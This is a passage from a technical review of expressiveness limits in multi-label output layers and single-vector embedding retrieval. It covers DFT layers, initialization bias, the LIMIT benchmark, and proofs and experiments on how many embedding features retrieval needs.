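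On BioASQ and OpenImages, a DFT layer with 100 trainable columns (201 features in all) and an ordinary layer with 200 features could both output all 10,000 test label sets with a radius of at least 1. On MIMIC-III, a DFT layer with 50 trainable columns (211 features in all) could output all 3,371 test label sets, while an ordinary layer with 200 features could output 3,370. The ordinary layer did slightly better when the radius had to be at least 1, with 3,370 sets to the DFT layer's 3,356.

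The fair way to compare layers depends on what the designer needs to limit. If that is the number of trainable parameters, the fair comparison is by that number rather than by width, because the fixed columns need no training or storage. The extra features do make the linear map larger. Counting the map, a DFT layer with 25 trainable columns has as many trainable parameters as an ordinary layer with about 29 features on BioASQ, 34 on MIMIC-III and 47 on OpenImages. The ordinary layers with 50 features have more trainable parameters than the DFT layer on all three datasets, but they could still output far fewer of the label sets in the test data.

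The extra width may also explain some of the gain in accuracy. Godey and Artzi point out that the training signal reaching the encoder can have at most as many independent directions as there are features, whatever function turns the features into scores. They studied language models, but the limit follows from the chain rule, so it also holds for sigmoid layers. On MIMIC-III, the DFT layer with 25 trainable columns can pass back up to 186 directions instead of 25. An encoder could learn better from the extra directions even if no label set had been missing.

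Width cannot explain the BioASQ result, however, because the DFT layer had 201 features and the ordinary layer had 200. The DFT layer scored higher with half the trainable parameters. The way the researchers started training could still explain the difference.

### Faster training and the starting bias

On BioASQ and OpenImages, the DFT models took about 25 percent less time to converge. Grivas and colleagues attribute this to how they initialized the layer.

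At the start of training, an ordinary sigmoid layer produces scores close to zero, which means a probability of about one half for every label. For BioASQ, this amounts to expecting about 10,000 headings on each abstract. The first column of the DFT layer has the same value, 1/√n, in every row, so a single feature can shift all scores equally. The researchers set the starting bias of that feature, in the linear map, to

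√n × ln(k / (n − k))

Every label then starts with a probability of about k/n. For BioASQ, the feature starts at about −847, every score at about −6, and every probability at 0.25 percent.

This greatly reduces the initial loss. The loss for a label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, present or absent. At a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 for every label. If every label instead starts with a 0.25 percent probability of being present, the average loss per label for an abstract with 10 headings is about 0.0055, less than a hundredth as much. In the researchers' loss curves for 100 trainable columns, the DFT models' loss started lower and stayed lower.

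An ordinary layer could get the same head start from a bias for each label, which adds as many parameters as one more column. Grivas acknowledges in the thesis that separate biases matched to each label's frequency might work even better than the shared value. The researchers note that Schultheis and Babbar (2022) had described a similar starting bias for multi-label classifiers, though not in a neural network.

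The trick is probably the main reason for the faster training, but nobody has measured how much of the 25 percent it accounts for. Measuring this would require training a DFT layer without the trick, or an ordinary layer with it. The same runs would show whether the head start contributed to the higher F1 scores. The exact frequencies in the fixed columns seem to matter little for accuracy, since letting the model learn the angles had little effect in early experiments.

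### Whether a wide ordinary layer is enough

With 400 or 500 features, the ordinary layers could output every label set in the test data. The encoders produce at least that many numbers (500, 768 and 2,432), and the layers that failed had fewer features because the researchers had inserted a linear map to reduce them. A team that passed all of the encoder's numbers to the output layer might never see a failure, so an ordinary layer and a check after training look sufficient in that case.

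Grivas and colleagues reply that passing every test example does not guarantee that a network can output label sets that have not occurred yet. In their own results with 200 features on MIMIC-III, the median run could output all 1,631 label sets in the validation data but only 3,370 of the 3,371 in the test data. Since both medians come from the same three runs, at least one run must have passed on the validation data but been unable to output a label set in the test data. Anyone who had chosen the number of features by checking the validation data would have missed that failure.

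The failure was also rare, about as rare as one would expect after a check of 1,631 records that found no failures. But the rate can be higher than average among patients with many diagnoses, since the missing sets tend to have many labels. A hospital could check those patients' records separately, although it would have fewer of them.

Nobody has found a set of up to 80 codes that the 500-feature layer cannot output, or proved that there is none. The null-vector argument shows only that there is some set of at most 250 codes it cannot output, and no patient in the data has close to 250 codes. Searching the weights for a null vector with 80 or fewer positive entries would be a stricter test than checking more patients, because it would look directly for sets the layer cannot output.

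The guarantee for unseen sets does not ensure that their regions are wide enough to hit, so anyone using a DFT layer also has to check a sample of these sets and generalize from it. With 50 trainable columns, 3,356 sets in the sample have a radius of 1 or more under the DFT layer, compared with 1,515 under the other layer. With 500 columns, the two layers are equal.

The two approaches can also be combined. Adding the 161 fixed columns to a clinical model with 500 trainable ones increases the trainable parameters after the encoder by less than 2 percent. In a wide layer, this protects against strictly impossible outputs, though the experiments provide no evidence that it would change many predictions. There is more reason to use the DFT layer when limited memory forces the trainable part to be narrow.

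For ordinary layers, Grivas also suggests starting with at least 2k + 1 features and then testing whether more are needed. The results fit this rule of thumb. It gives 101 features for BioASQ and OpenImages, where the ordinary layers missed 49 and 3 test label sets, respectively, at a width of 100 and none at 200. It gives 161 for MIMIC-III, where the ordinary layer missed 234 at a width of 100 and one at 200.

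### Later work on a related task

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments, or another application of the DFT layer, since the paper came out in 2024. The closest later work concerns knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "this drug treats this disease". Given a subject and a relation, a model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Several entities can be correct, and together they form a label set.

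*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) shows that 2c + 1 features are enough to give every correct answer a positive score and every other entity a negative one, where c is the largest number of correct answers to any question. This is the same bound as for the DFT layer, but here it can be impractically large. In ogbl-biokg, a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, questions have 37 correct answers on average, but one has 29,328, so the bound is 58,657 features.

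A better order of the entities lowers the sufficient number of features. Badreddine and colleagues used a fast heuristic to place entities that share questions near each other, so that the correct answers form fewer unbroken runs. This reduced the number to 6,051 for ogbl-biokg and by a factor of four to seven for three other graphs. Grivas had suggested ordering labels in a similar way. However, the smaller number is sufficient only for the answers already in the graph, and new facts could split them into more runs.

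Badreddine and colleagues also doubt that gradient training would easily find weights of this kind. A DFT layer avoids part of the problem by fixing its weights in advance, but the encoder still has to learn to produce vectors in very thin regions.

The experiments used a mixture of four softmax distributions instead of a DFT layer. Performance was measured by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of each correct answer, after removing other known correct answers from the list. On the smallest of the four main graphs, the best ordinary model scored 0.321 with 200 features and 0.331 with 1,000, so the narrower layer reduced the score only slightly. On the three larger graphs, the mixture raised the score of 1,000-feature models by 0.021 to 0.035 on average. Widening ordinary layers to 5,000 features lowered performance because it required training on smaller batches.

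The softmax mixture experiments also included a kind of control that the DFT experiments lack. Each softmax in the mixture has its own small network that transforms the features, which could improve results even without mixing. On ogbl-biokg, one ordinary model scored 0.801. Adding the small network but keeping a single softmax raised this to 0.821, and using four raised it to 0.837, so more than half of the gain came from the added network. An equivalent control for the DFT layer would replace its sines and cosines with the same number of fixed random columns and give both versions the same starting probabilities. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the DFT columns.

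## Experiments in document retrieval

In search systems that compare vectors, documents take the place of labels, as in the earlier results on margins. A network computes a vector, called an embedding, for each document in advance, and the system stores these embeddings in an index, which serves as W. When a user enters a query, a network computes the query's feature vector, and the system returns the k documents with the highest scores.

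Document retrieval depends only on the order of the scores, so the cutoff between returned and omitted documents can change from query to query. This makes retrieval easier than multi-label classification. But training cannot adjust each document's vector separately, because a network has to compute the vectors from text, including the text of documents that were not in the training data.

### Optimizing the vectors directly

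To find out how many features the geometry itself requires, Weller and colleagues optimized vectors directly, without neural networks. They created one vector of length 1 for each of n documents and one for each possible pair of documents. They then used gradient descent to adjust the vectors so that each pair's query vector would give its two documents the highest scores. They regard this as a best case because the optimization uses all the correct answers and doesn't involve interpreting text. For each number of features, they added documents one at a time until the optimization no longer got every pair right.

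| Features | Documents at the first failure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to wider vectors, it predicts the first failure at about 500,000 documents for 512 features, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the widest embeddings in use cannot represent all combinations of documents for web-scale search. The estimate for 4,096 features is for vectors about 90 times as wide as the widest they tested.

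### Why a failed search proves little

The earlier construction from sines and cosines contradicts the fitted curve. With four features, it can rank any pair first, however many documents there are, yet the optimization with four features failed at ten documents. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) uses the same points to study models that match images with text. The points lie on a sphere, so the construction still works when vectors must have length 1. With a cutoff fixed at zero, five features are enough.

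Ordinary precision is enough for ten documents. If they are evenly spaced along the curve, the two documents in the hardest pair score 0.015 higher than any other document, on a scale from −1 to 1. As with the reflection search for softmax classes, a failed search for a vector does not prove that none exists.

Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (2026), prove that the required number of features is proportional to k and does not depend on the number of documents. This holds for inner products, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. They write that their result contradicts the experiments by Weller and colleagues, but both can be true, because suitable vectors can exist even though the one procedure used in the experiments did not find them. The theorem does refute Weller and colleagues' inference that real models must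 fail wherever free vectors do. In simulations by Wang, Yin and colleagues, the number of features that optimization needed grew at most logarithmically with the number of documents.

Much of the difference comes from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, which is common in text retrieval. It applies softmax to a query's scores for all documents and is lower when the relevant ones get high probability. This suits queries with one relevant document better than queries with two.

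In the version that Bangachev and colleagues analyze, each relevant document has its own term in the loss. If a query has two relevant documents, their softmax probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the loss is at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and it can approach that value only if their scores are nearly equal. Suppose the two documents score 0.9 and 0.5, all others score far lower, and the loss multiplies scores by 20 before the softmax. The ranking is perfect, but the loss is about 8, and a larger multiplier increases the loss.

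The formula that Weller and colleagues print adds the two probabilities before taking the logarithm, which creates the opposite problem. The loss is close to zero when one relevant document scores far above all the irrelevant ones, even if the other relevant document ranks low.

The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Any pair on the wrong side of the cutoff adds at least ln 2 (about 0.69) to the loss, so a total below that proves every answer is right. Bangachev and colleagues compared the sigmoid loss with InfoNCE for k = 2, using 20 to 240 documents, 5 to 30 features and 100,000 training steps per run. InfoNCE needed more features as they added documents, as in the earlier experiment, where 240 documents took 29 features. The sigmoid loss needed close to five, almost regardless of the number of documents. Results for k = 3 were similar.

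The mismatch between InfoNCE and the goal cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient descent also did not find four-feature vectors that bring the InfoNCE loss as close to its minimum as desired. The sine and cosine construction can produce such vectors by giving both relevant documents exactly the same score and using a large enough multiplier.

Weller and colleagues have answered part of this criticism in a revised version of their paper. The first version included a bound based on sign rank, which did not require a margin. They now acknowledge that this bound depends only on k, and they rely on the packing bound, which does require a margin. They also say that earlier results with the sigmoid loss raise open questions about learnability, and note that InfoNCE optimizes for the widest possible margin. But that does not explain why InfoNCE needs more features, because the sigmoid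 loss produced wider margins in the experiments by Bangachev and colleagues.

They also object that the low-dimensional construction needs infinite precision in general and is therefore not feasible in practice. The precision it needs depends on the size of the collection. With four features and 46 evenly spaced documents, the score gap for the hardest pair is about 0.00003, which is large enough for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With 50,000 documents, the gap is about 2 × 10^−17, which is too small even for 64-bit arithmetic. The objection therefore holds for large collections in which every pair must be retrievable, but not for small ones.

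### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists 48 things that a person likes. Its 1,000 queries are questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has two relevant documents. The relevant documents all come from the same set of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, so nearly every possible pair is the answer to some query. A small version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents.

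The table shows recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top 2, 20 or 100 results.

| Model | Features | LIMIT, top 2 | LIMIT, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 | 46 documents, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
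| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Arctic Embed L | 1,024 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% | 76.0% |
| ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | one per word | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Random choice | – | 0.004% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% |

BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, comes close to solving the task. ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, keeps a separate vector for each token. It finds the best match in the document for each query token and combines these matches into a score. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when Weller and colleagues gave it the queries and the 46 documents together.

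When the researchers replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, recall fell by more than 89 percent for BM25, which relies on word matching, and by 39 percent for Qwen3 Embedding.

In October 2026, Wikum and colleagues reported a top-2 recall of 1.5 percent on LIMIT for a 2,560-feature version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They reported 52.5 percent for ModernColBERT, more than twice the figure in the table, so the scores depend considerably on the test setup. The single-vector models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

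Wider vectors usually scored higher. When Weller and colleagues cut Promptriever's vectors from 4,096 to 32 features, top-2 recall on the small version fell from 54 to 6 percent. Part of this loss probably came from the cutting itself, since Promptriever was not trained to work with shortened vectors. But width also matters for trained models in general. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives formulas that accurately predict retrieval performance from the number of features.

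A lack of features still cannot explain the failures on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues point out that the free vectors needed only 12 features for all pairs of the 46 documents, and they take this as a sign of other weaknesses in the models. The full dataset adds 49,954 documents that no query needs. These could all share one vector, so four features would again be enough, with a score gap of about 0.00003.

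### What trained models get wrong on LIMIT

Those four features would work only for a fixed list of queries. A more natural solution, which also works for new documents and queries, gives each item its own feature and gives each document a 1 for every item it lists. LIMIT has about 1,850 items, so this solution fits into the vectors of every single-vector model in the table except Arctic Embed.

Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that nearly perpendicular directions can replace the separate features, which saves space when the lists are short and the vocabulary is large. They then look for other reasons why models do badly.

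One possible cause of the errors is the wording of the items. Many items consist of several tokens, and some resemble each other, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". S and colleagues replaced the items with dissimilar single-token nouns. Top-2 recall rose from 27 to 97 percent for ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, but only from 0.75 to 2.15 percent for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a single-vector model. The original wording therefore explains most of ModernColBERT's errors but few of Qwen3-Embedding's.

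Another possible cause is unfamiliar data, since few ordinary documents are long lists of unrelated things. Weller and colleagues had rejected this explanation after they trained a model on similar queries about other items and its top-10 recall on LIMIT never exceeded 2.8 percent. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, top-2 recall reached 96.5 percent. But S and colleagues raised top-10 recall from about 1 to 40 percent by fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on 848 other queries, and concluded that unfamiliar data is a major cause.

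Much of that gain may come from a shortcut. The answers to all test queries are among the same 46 documents, so a model that learns only to prefer those documents and then guesses among them would get a top-2 recall of 4.3 percent, a top-10 recall of 22 percent and a top-50 recall of 100 percent. The fine-tuned model's top-50 recall was also 100 percent. In another experiment, S and colleagues trained on 800 of the 1,000 LIMIT queries and tested on the other 200. Recall was 4.75 percent for the top 2, 18 percent for the top 10 and 100 percent for the top 50, about what guessing among the 46 documents would give.

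Some fine-tuned models learned more than this. Training one model on queries about two items at once, such as who likes quokkas and apples, raised its top-2 recall on LIMIT to 28 percent. That is well above guessing, but the training queries covered the same items as the test queries. The model's top-100 recall on MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches, fell from 63 to 23 percent. Fine-tuning ModernColBERT on LIMIT gave it perfect scores there and lowered its score on MS MARCO by only one percentage point.

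S and colleagues also point to "drowning", in which relevant documents get lost as a collection grows. Similarity scores are noisy, so adding irrelevant documents makes it more likely that one of them scores high by chance. In their simplified model, each item has a random direction and a document's vector is the rescaled sum of its items' directions. For a query about one item, a relevant document with 48 items scores about √(d/48) standard deviations above the average irrelevant document, where d is the number of features.

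With 1,024 features, this is 4.6 standard deviations, which about two in a million irrelevant documents would exceed. A typical relevant document in LIMIT would therefore rank at or near the top. Real models with at least that many features place only a few percent of the relevant documents in the top two, so random noise cannot be the main problem.

Real models place items closer together than random directions, which would be about 90 degrees apart. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, "black tea" and "iced tea" are 33 degrees apart, and even "feta cheese" and "wrestling" are only 62 degrees apart. Any list of things that a person likes therefore resembles any query about liking something. Single-vector fine-tuning changed these angles erratically. In ModernColBERT, it increased all four angles that S and colleagues list, from 15–20 degrees to 50–62 degrees.

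### Checking a frozen index

The free-vector experiments require every possible pair to be retrievable, but a real system needs to retrieve only the sets that its users' queries call for. Wikum and colleagues therefore ran a check after training. They kept the document vectors of an existing index fixed and, for each query in a dataset, searched for a query vector that would return the relevant documents.

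Their method is close to the linear program for softmax classes. Every relevant document p has to score higher than every irrelevant document q, which gives the constraints

x · (v_p − v_q) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here x is the query vector, v_p and v_q are document vectors, and ξ is a nonnegative slack with a separate value for each pair (p, q). The program minimizes half the squared length of x plus a penalty on the total slack. If all slacks are zero, x returns the whole set, which proves that the set is retrievable. Otherwise, x may still return part of the set, so the average recall of the query vectors found this way is a lower bound on the best recall the index allows. Unlike the exact check for single classes, this method does not show how much of an unretrievable set is impossible to retrieve.

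A LIMIT query has about 100,000 constraints. To keep the program manageable, the researchers start with a few and add others only when the current solution violates them. Processing a dataset of about 500,000 documents takes two to four hours.

They tested 20 datasets: LIMIT, 12 from BRIGHT and seven from BEIR. BRIGHT's questions often share few words with the relevant documents, and BEIR is a varied collection of search tasks. They built one index with DistilBERT (768 features) and another with Qwen3-Embedding-4B (2,560 features). For each dataset, they also fine-tuned the query encoder on some of the queries and tested it on the rest. The table gives results for some of the datasets. For a query with k relevant documents, recall is measured over the top k results.

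| Dataset | Relevant documents per query | Best recall found for the Qwen3 index | Tuned Qwen3, training queries | Tuned Qwen3, held-out queries | Tuned ModernColBERT, held-out queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 6.8% | 99.8% |
| Biology (BRIGHT) | 3.6 | 95.4% | 97.2% | 18.9% | 24.0% |
| Pony (BRIGHT) | 19.8 | 100% | 95.5% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| FiQA (BEIR) | 2.6 | 99.5% | 82.4% | 36.3% | 28.5% |
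| Quora (BEIR) | 1.6 | 98.4% | 94.2% | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TREC-COVID (BEIR) | 493.5 | 73.7% | 58.3% | 47.0% | 28.4% |

For each of the two indexes, the best recall found was above 95 percent on 17 of the 20 datasets. The clearest exception is TREC-COVID, where the best recall found for the DistilBERT index was only 49 percent. TREC-COVID has almost 500 relevant documents per query, and no large index with 768 features can return every set of more than 384 documents. The tuned single-vector query encoders retrieved more than 50 percent of the relevant documents for held-out queries on only three datasets, Pony, Quora and SciFact.

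The indexes could therefore return nearly all of the needed sets, but this does not show that their vectors contain the information a query encoder needs. Even random document vectors would pass the check when queries have few relevant documents. Suppose a query has five relevant documents and each document vector has 768 random features. A query vector in the average direction of the five vectors scores about 0.45 on each of them, while other documents score around zero, with a typical deviation of 0.04. This query vector retrieves the set, but computing it requires already knowing which five documents are relevant.

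The gap between training and held-out queries also depends on how the researchers trained the encoders. The BRIGHT datasets had 53 to 135 training queries each. The biology set had 72, so in 3,000 steps of 32 queries, the encoder trained on each query more than 1,300 times, which encourages memorization. On six of the seven BEIR tasks, tuning did not raise Qwen3's score. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is partly an artifact of their setup and that better encoders may exist.

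LIMIT has 700 training queries, and each relevant document is an answer to many of them. Qwen3 learned these queries perfectly but got only 6.8 percent on the held-out queries, close to the 4.3 percent expected from guessing among the 46 documents. It had apparently memorized which pair of documents belongs to each item, without learning to find an item in a list. ModernColBERT got 99.8 percent, because a multi-vector model can compare the words in the query directly with those in the document.

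That advantage largely disappears when matching words is not enough. Averaged over the 12 BRIGHT datasets, the tuned ModernColBERT scored 18 percent on held-out queries and the tuned Qwen3 scored 25 percent, but Qwen3 is also the larger model.

### When a good query encoder is hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a small, perfect query encoder can exist but be extremely hard to learn. In their constructed task, a query either contains or lacks each of P keywords. There is one document for each code of d bits, so there are n = 2^d documents. A document's vector is its code with each 0 replaced by 1 and each 1 replaced by −1.

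A hidden rule turns each query into a target code. Each bit of the target is a parity, which is 1 if the query contains an odd number of keywords from a certain group and 0 otherwise. For example, if the group is "waterproof" and "lightweight", a query with just one of these words sets the bit to 1, and a query with both or neither sets it to 0. A document is relevant if its code differs from the target in at most a fixed number of bits.

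If the encoder outputs the vector for the target code, each document's score is d minus twice the number of bits where its code differs from the target, so the relevant documents always rank first. A network with one hidden layer of d × P ReLU units can compute this vector.

The theorem concerns statistical-query learners, which can obtain averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance τ, but cannot access individual training examples. Gradient descent on batches of examples belongs to this class under certain conditions on batch size and numerical precision.

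Parities are hard to detect from averages because adding or removing one keyword from the group flips the bit. The researchers construct a family of about 2^(P/3)/n hidden rules, any two of which agree on the target for only one query in n, as two random guesses would. They prove that a single average can distinguish at most (n − 1)/τ² of these rules from chance. A learner therefore needs exponentially many averages to reliably beat random retrieval.

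For example, with 300 keywords, 1,024 documents and a tolerance of 0.001, there are about 10^27 possible rules, and each average can single out at most about 10^9 of them. A learner that succeeds at least half the time, whatever the rule, needs about 6 × 10^17 averages.

The same task is easy for a learner that can examine individual examples. Each example gives one equation for each bit of the target, and the researchers show that 2P examples (600 here) are almost certain to determine the rule. Solving the equations takes a number of steps proportional to P³. The examples therefore contain enough information, and the barrier is specific to learning from averages.

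Wikum and colleagues describe the task as contrived. It proves that a high ceiling does not guarantee that an encoder can be learned, but it does not explain the results on LIMIT, where the rule is whether a document lists an item. ModernColBERT learned that rule almost perfectly through gradient descent.

### Queries with very many relevant documents

The results showing that four or five features are sufficient all assume that each query has few relevant documents. For larger sets, the number of features can be a barrier. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) compares single-vector and multi-vector models by how well single vectors can approximate multi-vector scores. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to rankings in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*. They construct families of queries and documents for which single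 vectors need exponential size to rank all relevant documents first, while multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial size. Since 2k features can always rank k relevant documents first, some queries in these families must have exponentially many relevant documents.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested models on a related benchmark, ANDOR. Single-vector models did poorly and improved only slightly with fine-tuning, while multi-vector models started higher and improved substantially. The researchers think these results closely match their theory. But single-vector models show the same pattern on LIMIT, where a few features would be enough, so we can't conclude from these scores alone that the number of features limits their performance on ANDOR.
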